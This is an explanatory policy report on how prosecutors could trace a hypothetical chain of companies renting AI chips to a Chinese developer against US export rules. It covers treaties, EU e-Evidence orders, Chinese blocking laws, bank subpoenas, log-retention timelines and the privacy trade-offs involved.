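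The Malaysian treaty took effect on 21 January 2009, according to the United Nations' *Part I. Original treaties and international agreements registered*. Thailand is in an older FindLaw list of American treaties. All five countries have also joined the UN convention against organised crime, which can serve as a basis for requests about serious cross-border crimes committed by organised groups. Hong Kong suspended its treaty with the United States in August 2020.

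Where no treaty applies, a court can send a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Malaysia on Mutual Legal Assistance* warns that this can take a year or more, that the foreign court may decline, and that bank-secrecy laws may limit the answer.

The need for a matching crime is a serious obstacle in rental cases, because renting chips to a Chinese company without BIS's permission is not in itself a crime in Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors would do better to base the request on any lie the customer told to get the servers. If Birch got them by falsely telling Cedar that it was acting only for itself, this might count as cheating under local law, much as Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers. If nobody asked Birch whether it was acting for someone else, or Birch never answered, the request might fail.

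Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have also ratified a regional treaty that lets them ask one another for evidence (NUS Centre for International Law, *2004 Treaty on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*). Malaysian authorities investigating Birch could therefore obtain Cedar's records in Singapore without American involvement. But The Sun reports that FATF found Malaysia should make more use of such requests.

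### European orders, Chinese refusals and bank subpoenas

Since 18 August 2026, authorities in the European Union have been able to send orders for data in their own criminal cases directly to a provider's representative in another member state, which is much faster (Judge-Raza, 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). The provider must normally produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also issue a separate order requiring the provider to preserve data, generally for 60 days. The rules also apply to cloud companies outside Europe that have many users in the EU or target customers there, wherever they store the data.

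American investigators can't issue these orders, and a Malaysian neocloud that serves only Asian customers is probably outside the rules. The rules also exclude banks, according to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation*, so investigators still need the older procedures to get the records most likely to identify Alder. An order must generally go first to the provider that decides how customers' personal data is used. In a nested tenancy that might be the reseller, which could warn its customer. Authorities may go directly to the host if approaching the reseller could harm the investigation.

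China's 2018 law on international criminal assistance prohibits people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities without government approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a similar ban for data stored in China, with fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases. If an American court ordered Alder to name the engineers who used Birch's account, Alder could reply that Chinese law forbade it to answer. The request would then have to go through the 2001 agreement. A US judge noted in 2019 that over the previous decade China had produced bank records for only about 15 of roughly 50 American requests.

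US investigators can more easily pressure a foreign bank if it needs dollars. US law lets the Justice Department and the Treasury subpoena any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. Since 2021, these subpoenas have been able to cover any account at the bank, including one in Singapore or Shenzhen, if the records concern a suspected US crime or certain other matters. The bank can't have the subpoena cancelled solely because foreign secrecy law forbids it to answer. If it refuses, it can face penalties of up to $50,000 a day, and the government can order American banks to close its correspondent accounts.

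In 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that prosecutors should have requested the records through the 2001 US-China legal-assistance agreement. Complying could have exposed the banks to penalties under Chinese law, but the court gave more weight to the American national-security interest and to China's poor record of answering such requests.

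BIS can also request an end-use check, as it did with Megaspeed. Its officers need the host government's permission and the company's cooperation, and they cannot force Dogwood to open its customer files. But under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, the company can lose easy access to American goods, and after another 60 days BIS can start the process of adding it to the Entity List. A host that needs new chips every year therefore has a good reason to allow the check.

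### One request through the five companies

Suppose Elm and Dogwood are in Malaysia, Cedar and Birch are in Singapore, and Alder is in China. Prosecutors receive a tip on the last day of Alder's 90-day run and know only the serial number of one server. The table assumes that each foreign request takes a month to draft, that Malaysia answers in nine months, and that Singapore answers in ten weeks, its average. None of these times is guaranteed.

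| Company | Legal basis | Answer arrives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker in California | US subpoena | Day 21 | Dogwood bought the server and installed it in Elm's hall |
| Elm and Dogwood | Treaty with Malaysia | Day 321 | The lease, Cedar's account, network records |
| Cedar | Request to Singapore | Day 421 | Birch's file, invoices, login keys |
| Birch, through its bank | Second request to Singapore | Day 521 | The transfers from Alder |
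| Alder | Agreement with China | Perhaps never | The contract and the finished model |

Prosecutors would reach Alder's name after about 17 months. The bank records would still exist by then, but the logs might not. If Dogwood keeps login and network records for 90 days, and Malaysian police persuade it to stop deleting them 21 days after the run ends, the records still cover the last 69 days of the run. If nobody contacts Dogwood until a Malaysian court order arrives ten months later, it will have already deleted all the records from the run.

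Cedar's logs are more likely to be lost, because prosecutors can't ask a company to preserve anything before they know its name. On day 321, logs kept for 90 days would contain nothing about the run, but logs kept for 400 days would still cover the run's last 79 days.

Tracing dollar payments could be much faster. A dollar transfer between two Asian banks often passes through correspondent banks in New York, which keep a copy of the payment message. With Dogwood's name, prosecutors can subpoena those banks for payments to Dogwood and find Cedar. A second round of subpoenas gives them a list of Cedar's customers, which they can search for one whose monthly payments match the price of 2,048 chips. A third round shows who paid Birch. At three weeks a round, they would have Cedar's name on day 42 and possibly Alder's on day 84. They could then ask for Cedar's logs while a 90-day log still covered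 more than half of the run.

This works only if the money passes through New York. If Birch and Cedar have accounts at the same Singapore bank, that bank can move the dollars on its own books. Payments in ringgit or yuan also avoid the United States. Tracing a mirror transfer would lead investigators to the broker's partner instead of Alder.

The November 2026 rule may remove one of the slowest steps. For servers shipped since it took effect, the American manufacturer should have Dogwood's customer checks on file. If Cedar appears in them, BIS could learn its name in three weeks instead of ten months. A customer that Dogwood took on after the shipment would not be in that file.

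### Sovereignty and privacy

Governments object that a country should decide when a foreign prosecutor may read records stored there. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that the CLOUD Act only restored an accepted principle. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which more than 60 countries have joined, requires each member to be able to order a company in its territory to produce data the company controls, even if it is stored abroad. The department also argues that large cloud companies move data between countries so often that the data's location is a poor basis for deciding which government may ask for it.

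These arguments work well for a global e-mail service but less well for a training cluster, because Alder's servers stay in one hall in Johor for three months and their location is not in doubt. Malaysia can reasonably expect Americans to use the treaty it signed. Other governments could also use the principle that a company must hand over any data it controls. Beijing, for example, could order a Chinese cloud company to hand over an American customer's model from a data centre in Jakarta. The department accepts that countries may protect data from governments that abuse such powers, and the act therefore limits agreements to countries that respect certain rights.

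Privacy is a smaller problem here than in most criminal cases, because the important records concern companies and payments. But login records identify individual engineers, who may have done nothing wrong, and a warrant for content could give a rival government the model weights, a developer's most valuable trade secret. The US Justice Department says that warrants must describe specific evidence and that it does not use them to obtain trade secrets for American companies, but this may not reassure a foreign developer. Prosecutors could reduce the conflict by asking first for names, payments and login addresses, and for weights only if they need to prove which model the run produced.

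Hosts complain that faster orders leave them less time to protect customers. *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (Loksa, 2026) notes that providers generally have no independent remedy against a European order, although they can raise certain conflicts with foreign law. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, so a small neocloud with one lawyer will probably hand over the data when in doubt.

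Governments could make all these procedures more useful by requiring hosts to keep logs for longer, but this too would reduce privacy. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against laws that made telephone and internet companies keep everybody's connection records. A duty limited to tenants above the 12 million TPP threshold would affect far fewer people. Hosts would need to keep administrators' logins, public keys and the totals of large transfers for two years, and could delete the rest.
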